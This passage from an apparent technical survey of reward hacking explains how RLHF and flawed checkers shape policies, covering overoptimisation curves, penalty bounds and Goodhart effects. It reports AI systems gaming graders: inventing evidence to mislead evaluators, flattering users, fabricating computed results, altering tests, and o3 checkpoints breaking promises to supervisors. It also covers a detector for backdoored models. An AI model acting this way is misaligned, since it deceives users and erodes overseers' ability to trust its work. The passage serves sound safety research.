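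Carelessness doesn't explain it either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). In each of the three set-ups, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to make mistakes persuasive, since reinforcement learning alone doesn't.

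Training had changed the models' wrong answers in ways that made them harder for these evaluators to catch. Both question-answering models invented evidence, but the base policy's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained models argued more consistently and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations. The trained programming model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, and its tangled code pushed them towards testing instead of reading. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the base policy's program. Yet it passed every test that its evaluator wrote, while the base policy's program failed the first one.

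These results resemble deceptive inflation, since apparent quality and overestimation rose together. The baselines differ slightly, because Lang and colleagues compare a trained policy with the best possible one, whereas Wen and colleagues compared theirs with the policy they started from.

The evaluators were also wrong more than 40% of the time even before training, when guessing between the two answers would have been wrong 50% of the time. More time or expertise might reduce the effect, but the researchers didn't vary either. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each, and the programming reward was the researchers' imitation of human judgement. The result with the Chatbot Arena reward is the most relevant to ordinary practice, because nobody designed that reward for the experiment.

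Wen and colleagues also tested an automatic detector that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity, but it did no better than the evaluators. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger. On the RLHF-trained programming model, it was little better than guessing. Tests on models deliberately trained to deceive may therefore overstate how well a detector would work on behaviour that training produces by accident.

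### Approval of agreeable answers

Users rate a chatbot's advice before they have acted on it and seen the consequences, and often before anyone who might disagree has heard about it. A system trained on these ratings can get high ratings by being *sycophantic*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them more than they deserve.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

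OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. Its behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28.

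This is the clearest public case of user approval contributing to worse behaviour in a widely used system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

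Controlled experiments have since shown that people do rate flattering advice more highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed users' actions. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature.

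The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a single reply. People rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were more willing to use it again.

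The same replies made people's judgement worse. After a sycophantic chat about a real conflict, participants rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who had talked to the non-sycophantic chatbot. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't weaken its influence.

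Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on users' satisfaction has probably made models more sycophantic. They didn't train any models, so their experiments show only that there is an incentive for sycophancy. They also relied on participants' own ratings of quality, and people may want reassurance. If so, high ratings for sycophantic replies partly reflect users' preferences, not just mistakes about what they can't see.

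Missing information still seems to play a part. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is what a user who knows only their own side most needs to hear. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest. In Lang and colleagues' model, an agent can choose what the overseer sees, but the overseer always interprets it by the same rule. A chatbot that makes users more certain they were right may also change the beliefs they use to judge its next answer.

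## How optimisation magnifies errors in the learned reward

A learned reward can match human judgements on almost every test comparison and still lead to a policy that behaves badly. Test comparisons mostly show ordinary behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest score. That behaviour may score highest because it is good or because the learned reward overestimates it.

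### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 equally common ways of answering a prompt, with true values between 0 and 1. The learned reward equals the true value for 999 of them, but gives a score of 1.1 to the other one, which is worthless. Only about one test pair in 500 includes the worthless answer, so the reward ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. But a policy that maximises the score gives the worthless answer every time.

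Weaker optimisation does less harm. In *best-of-n sampling*, a system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps the worthless answer whenever that answer appears, which happens 1% of the time with 10 answers, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. A larger test set wouldn't help much, because it would only measure the 99.8% more precisely.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Fluri and colleagues that a low average error in the reward doesn't generally guarantee low regret. It also mentions an experiment in which training with the reward model that scored best on RewardBench, a standard test, produced the weakest policy.

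### When picking the highest score still helps

Errors don't always ruin selection. Suppose the true quality X of an answer follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is X + Z, where the error Z has the same distribution and is independent of X. Among 100 answers, the truly best one has an average quality of 2.5. The answer with the highest score scores about 3.5, but half of that is luck, because quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores:

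expected quality at score s = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) = s / 2

The chosen answer therefore has a true quality of about 1.8, below 2.5 but much better than a random pick. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to argue that if all errors were of this kind, true reward would never fall as the score rose. The argument doesn't cover errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are more common.

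If quality and error are correlated, the numerator becomes Var(X) + Cov(X, Z), and the denominator becomes the variance of the score. The covariance is negative if the error tends to be higher for worse answers. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.6. The numerator is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a true quality of −0.3 on average. Testing the reward on ordinary pairs of answers would reveal the problem, because it ranks only 46% of them correctly.

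An error in the learned reward is much harder to detect when it matters only among extreme answers. Suppose the reward is an answer's length L, measured in standard deviations above the average, while true quality is L − L²/4. Extra length then improves an answer up to L = 2 and makes it worse beyond that. The reward ranks a pair wrongly only if the two lengths add up to more than 4, which happens in 0.2% of random pairs.

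| Answers to choose from | True quality with independent error (75% of pairs ranked correctly) | True quality when choosing by length (99.8% of pairs ranked correctly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | −1.1 |

The less accurate reward is the safer one to optimise.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train and test smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the true reward.

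They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two formulas fitted the true reward:

best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly errors overtake them. With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. The team chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

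*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods, and correcting for answer length didn't reduce the problem.

The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes and found almost the same overoptimisation in both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result for direct alignment in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. In direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, which may be why its size matters more.

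Collecting new feedback during training can delay the decline in true reward. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final true reward, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work that also found diminishing gains from repeated rounds.

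Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one based on a version of the selection example. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. At best, it can pick the finest of the answers it has seen compared, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. If σ is the spread of true quality, K the allowed KL divergence and p the chance that an answer suits a given prompt,

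gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by only about 2.3. The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward closely followed √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and used no human labels, so the rule still needs testing on trained policies and real people.

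### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Researchers can plant a known error in an automatic checker and observe how it affects the policy trained with it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with a different planted error in each run. They then measured the models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

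| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
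| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right. The random errors mostly slowed learning, as the theory based on J predicts. Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage because the policies learned to avoid them. When the checker marked every English answer wrong, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

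The systematic false positives did far more harm, and the amount of harm depended on the behaviour that came with the trigger. The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum properly. Soon almost every answer passed, which left no differences in reward to learn from. The model rewarded for "python" began to write code that it couldn't run and then make up the result.

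An error rate measured before training does not reliably predict this, because a checker can have a very low false-positive rate until the policy finds the trigger. A lower initial error rate can even come with worse training. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the "close enough" rule to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at first but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule led the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

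They explain the differences with two quantities. The first is how often the policy produces the trigger before training. The second is the trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average of

(true reward − average for the question) / standard deviation for the question

over all answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the policy's other answers to the same questions. The team tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

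| Phrase that guarantees a pass | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

When a phrase that makes answers pass accompanies good answers, both become more common, and learning stalls once every answer passes. If the phrase accompanies bad answers but is rare, it tends to die out because the policy also learns to pass with correct answers. If it is common, the bad behaviour spreads before this can happen. The policy trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

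Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a rule that the damage follows "conditional advantage times initial frequency". Both quantities matter, but their product doesn't rank the outcomes by severity. It is −0.017 for the phrase that caused a collapse, −0.008 for the harmless one, and 0.011 for "add the first", which caused a plateau. It is better to ask separately whether the policy will find the trigger and what it will be doing when it does.

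The "python" error also became harmless when it fired only half the time, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. When it fired 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the harmless case to a conditional advantage that was too low, but Egashira and colleagues define conditional advantage by the true reward, which doesn't depend on how often the error fires. Another possible explanation is that a made-up result that passes half the time earns 0.5 on average, while a model that has learned the arithmetic earns nearly 0.9. Early in training, making up results still earns more, but if the policy rarely writes "python" at that stage, it may learn the arithmetic before it learns to exploit the error.

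Using a perfect checker on some training steps also helped. Doing so on one step in ten largely eliminated the plateaus, although the policies usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect checker on every second step.

### Errors in real checkers

Policies also learn to exploit errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model used as a judge that tended to approve answers opening with a stock phrase about reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of such a phrase. Another judge sometimes passed blank answers, and 5 of the 10 training runs that used it on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into producing nothing. Since the other five runs used the same judge, whether a policy finds an error can depend on chance.

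Optimisation leaves some real errors in the reward unexploited. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied wrong programs that pass the tests in a widely available suite. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaky tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The leaks differ from task to task, so perhaps no single habit could have exploited them all.

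The type of checker also affects how easily a policy can fool it. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy learned to fool a checker that writes out its verdict but not one that only classifies answers. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers isn't enough to tell which is harder to fool, since model-based checkers can be more accurate than rule-based ones on such tests and still be easier to fool.

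### Removing one bias can strengthen another

When developers notice that a policy exploits a bias in the reward, such as a preference for long answers, they often correct the reward for it. Lamparth and colleagues show that the policy may then switch to exploiting a different bias, and they call this switch *reward bias substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with a widely used reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token.

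| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. Shorter answers may also leave out useful reasoning, so the shift to confidence may not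 explain the whole fall in accuracy.

No score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes something useful, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. The proof changes only the base policy and keeps the test set, the learned reward and the correction the same. Every test score therefore stays the same, but the trained policies have different outcomes.

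Developers can tell these outcomes apart by training a policy on the corrected reward and measuring both its true reward and the features they weren't trying to change. True reward is hard to measure on open-ended tasks, but length, confidence and sycophancy are easier to track. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had enough evidence to show that it worked cleanly. Twelve improved the trained policy's results but weren't fully checked for new biases, and five lowered true reward in at least one setting.

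One published correction for length bias cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole test set. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the leading reward models tested favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. This bias matters for best-of-n sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt, but it was not visible in the correlation across the whole test set.

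### Models that follow the grader

The policies in these experiments found errors in the learned reward by trial and error. A more capable model may instead work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Ordinary tests can miss it, because a reward-seeking model does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards that.

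The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos, with a different set for each copy. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. In the second, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders insisted on finishing tasks at any cost. A model that follows only the leaders' wishes should be more honest after training on the first set, and a reward-seeking model should be more honest after training on the second.

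Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming work only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
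|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The team also taught the models that graders and other authorities preferred different programming styles, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. The balance between the other three changed much less, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks, but results on others were mixed.

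Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained versions of two models on programming tasks that the models could pass by altering the tests. With this training, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary capability training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents extensively to get reliable results, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the method failed. The o3 results come from intermediate versions of the model, not the one OpenAI released.

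Reward-seeking could still make errors in a reward more dangerous. In the arithmetic experiments, a harmful trigger often had no effect if the policy rarely produced it. This rarity offers less protection if a model can infer what the grader rewards and produce the trigger deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the reward, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

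## Keeping the trained policy close to its starting point

People mostly judge behaviour that the base policy produced, so a learned reward is most reliable for behaviour of that kind. The main safeguard against its errors is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In theory, the right kind of penalty can guarantee that training does no harm. The KL penalty in standard RLHF lacks that guarantee but often works well in practice.

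A formula in *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows what the KL penalty does. In the policy that best balances learned reward against the penalty, the odds of answer A against answer B are

(odds under the base policy) × exp((learned reward of A − learned reward of B) / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, an answer that the base policy gives a thousand times less often than another must score 6.9 points higher to become equally common. The penalty holds back unusual answers whether they are good or bad. If the base policy gives two answers equally often, the learned reward alone decides which one becomes more common, so a mistake about which is better passes straight into the policy.

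The KL penalty mainly makes up for a reward model's tendency to overrate unfamiliar answers. In an experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training on an ordinary reward model went much better with the penalty than without it. With a reward model made pessimistic so that it no longer overrated such answers, training went better without the penalty.

### A definition of reward hacking

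Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for behaviour that scores well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one. The term is hard to define precisely. Suppose a designer rewarded the exact opposite of what they wanted. The true reward would fall, but few people would call that hacking, because the designer's reward was never a reasonable proxy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both a reasonable proxy and reward hacking relative to the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, a policy past the peak of an overoptimisation curve is not hacking until its true reward drops below the base policy's.

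One example is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed. In normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But a car trained to maximise average speed stops on the slip road and blocks it. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, while the cars behind the blockage never arrive.

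### What the penalty can guarantee

The theorem in *Correlated Proxies* uses a penalty based on the policy's *occupancy measure* μ, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If μ₀ is the base policy's occupancy measure, the chi-squared divergence between the two is

χ² = Σ (μ² / μ₀) − 1

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. It is zero if the policies behave identically. If the trained policy keeps half of what the base policy does, in the same proportions, and drops the rest, every remaining μ is twice μ₀ and χ² = 2 − 1 = 1. If it does anything that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite.

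Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. For any policy with a finite χ², Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) under the base policy. Changing the policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest is r times the true gain.

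Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found a sharper bound by working out the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

The table applies both bounds to policies with χ² = 1, for which the largest possible proxy gain is 1.

| Correlation r | Proxy gain | True gain, original bound | True gain, sharper bound |
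|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | at least 0.50 | at least 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | at least 0.27 | at least 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | at least 0.07 | at least 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | at least −0.13 | at least −0.12 |

In the last row, neither bound guarantees an improvement, so the true reward may have fallen. Both bounds cross zero at the same proxy gain, √((1 − r²) × χ²), which is 0.87 for r = 0.5 and 0.60 for r = 0.8. The sharper bound therefore guarantees larger improvements, but only for policies where the other bound already guarantees some improvement.

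The chatbot with 1,000 equally common answers, one of them worthless but with a score of 1.1, shows how the penalty helps. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between score and true value is 0.993. A policy that always gives the worthless answer has a proxy gain of 2.07, but its χ² is 999, so the original bound on its true gain is −1.74, close to the actual −1.73. A policy that keeps the higher-scoring half of the answers has a proxy gain of only 0.87, but its χ² is 1 and its guaranteed true gain is 0.75. Training on the bound therefore favours this second policy, whereas training on the proxy alone would favour the first.

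The base policy has a bound of zero, so a policy that maximises the bound can't do worse than the base policy, though it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks where no policy has a bound above zero, even though some policy would improve on the base policy in both proxy and true reward.

All of this assumes that someone knows r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. A learned reward with a small average error on the base policy's behaviour correlates strongly with the true reward. For example, if its squared error averages 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9. But developers usually measure that error against the overseers' judgements, so a systematic error in those judgements would make r look higher than it is.

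### Limiting actions and limiting their consequences

The KL penalty in RLHF compares what two policies do in each state, but not which states they reach. In a task with many steps, small changes in action can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin, trained on a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions look almost the same. Over time, the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, which rarely happens under the base policy.

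Suppose an agent starts in a good state and can slip into a bad one that it can't leave. The base policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and the trained policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their action distributions is only 0.004 per step, but after 50 steps the base policy is still in the good state 61% of the time and the trained policy only 36% of the time. If the proxy reward is slightly higher in the bad state, a penalty on the per-step divergence will do little to prevent this change.

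Laidlaw and colleagues use a task of this kind to prove that penalties comparing only actions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. The proof covers a very broad family of penalties, including KL and χ². For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the distinction between comparing actions and comparing states disappears, because the answer doesn't lead to any further states. The distinction matters for systems that hold long conversations or use tools, where the environment responds to each action.

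The choice between KL and χ² also matters, because χ² rises much faster when a policy concentrates on rare behaviour.

| Share of the base policy's behaviour that the trained policy keeps | KL | χ² | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 2.3 | 9 | 3 |
| One thousandth | 6.9 | 999 | 31.6 |

If a trained policy always does something, the KL penalty is about ten times as large when the base policy does it one time in a thousand as when the base policy does it half the time. The √χ² penalty is more than thirty times as large. A χ² penalty can therefore be weak enough to allow moderate changes and still prevent a policy from settling on something the base policy almost never does.

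### Five tasks with a known true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on the traffic and insulin tasks and three others. In a simulated pandemic, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The third was a chatbot task, where the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the true reward was one with 8 billion. The base policies for traffic, insulin and the pandemic imitated existing strategies, such as a standard model of human driving.

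The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best strength for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
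| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |

Without a penalty, training led to reward hacking in all five tasks. Penalties on actions alone prevented the worst of it but did not clearly improve on the base policy in two tasks. The insulin policy was slightly worse than the base policy, and the pandemic policy differed from it by no more than the variation between runs. Policies trained with a penalty on states and actions outperformed the base policy on every task where that penalty differed from one on actions alone.

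Safety limited performance in the pandemic task. The best result with any penalty was −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. The −10.24 came from a KL penalty on states alone, an exception to the general pattern that χ² did as well as KL or better.

The chatbot's gains were small. When another language model compared its answers with the base policy's, the χ² version won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every run. The KL version's median win rate across five runs was 51.5%, but it won only 12% of comparisons in one of them.

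These results use the best strength for each penalty, which the team found by checking the true reward. Liu and colleagues object that this is impossible when the true reward is unknown. A poor choice can greatly lower the true reward. In the traffic task, a KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −1.33 thousand at a strength of 0.00025, but −45.72 thousand at 0.0001. Liu and colleagues instead choose the setting with the best worst-case result, which doesn't require the true reward. But each worst case assumes a value of r, so they still have to decide which value to believe.

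Measuring occupancy is also difficult, because nobody can list every state that a policy might reach. Both teams train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and use its output to estimate μ/μ₀. Liu and colleagues found that the original method updated the discriminator too few times. Its policies still reached states that the base policy never visits, where the theorem's guarantee does not hold. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits, but it may still miss rare events.

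### Errors with heavy tails

Even when actions and states are equivalent, as they are for a chatbot, a KL penalty can fail if the learned reward contains extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error. The outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A tail is *heavy* if the chance of an error exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light* otherwise.

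If the error in the learned reward has a light tail and is independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality, without limit if quality is unbounded. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average learned reward while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily small.

The proof uses a policy that makes extreme scores slightly more common. If the policy raises the chance of a score above t to 10/t, its average score rises by about 10 or more, whatever the value of t. The table shows how far this policy moves from a base policy whose chance of exceeding t is e^(−t) (a light tail) or 1/t³ (a heavy tail).

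| t | New chance of a score above t | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With a light tail, higher scores are so rare that aiming for them does not reduce the KL divergence. With a heavy tail, they are common enough that the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the extreme scores are errors and true quality has a light tail, the higher reward brings almost no improvement in true quality, because the policy barely differs from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It need not count as reward hacking under the definition based on the base policy, since the true reward may stay level instead of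 falling.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. A policy must also produce an extreme answer before it can learn from its score, and in the heavy-tailed example an answer initially has a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring above 1,000.

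The last column of the table shows that χ² grows where KL shrinks, which suggests a remedy. As long as the learned reward has a finite variance under the base policy, a limit on χ² also limits how far the reward's average can rise. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for a family of penalties that includes a version of χ². The proof covers many heavy tails, though not ones as heavy as 1/t³. In the paper's experiments, the learned reward agreed more closely with a separate measure of true reward under the stricter penalties than under KL. But the theorem only keeps the learned reward from growing without limit, and doesn't show that the true reward improves.

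### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The Pythia model's scores for the random strings and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts followed a roughly normal distribution, which has a light tail. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random strings had a heavy tail.

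Random samples reveal little about the most extreme scores, so the team also searched for strings that Starling would rate as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, while the chatbot's texts averaged 0.33. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, where a small divergence produces a large reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so it can't rule out heavier tails.

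Zhang and colleagues likewise note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and had to create heavy tails artificially for some of their tests. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the overoptimisation measured in these models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the true quality are not independent, in which case the guarantee does not hold even for light tails.

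In one example, the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and the others have no error. A very high score is far more likely to come from an ordinary answer with a lucky error than from an excellent one. As selection for high scores becomes stricter, the average quality of the chosen answers falls back to zero, the same as without selection.

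Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by giving the reward an upper limit, as a pass/fail checker does. This can introduce new errors if the true reward has extreme values. For instance, a share-trading program would treat a large loss the same as a ruinous one.

### When the base policy is an imitation

Penalizing a policy for moving away from the base policy is reassuring only if staying close to the base policy is safe. A language model's base policy is usually a predictor of human text, and developers trust it because they trust the people it imitates. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to the predictor without behaving like the people the predictor imitates.

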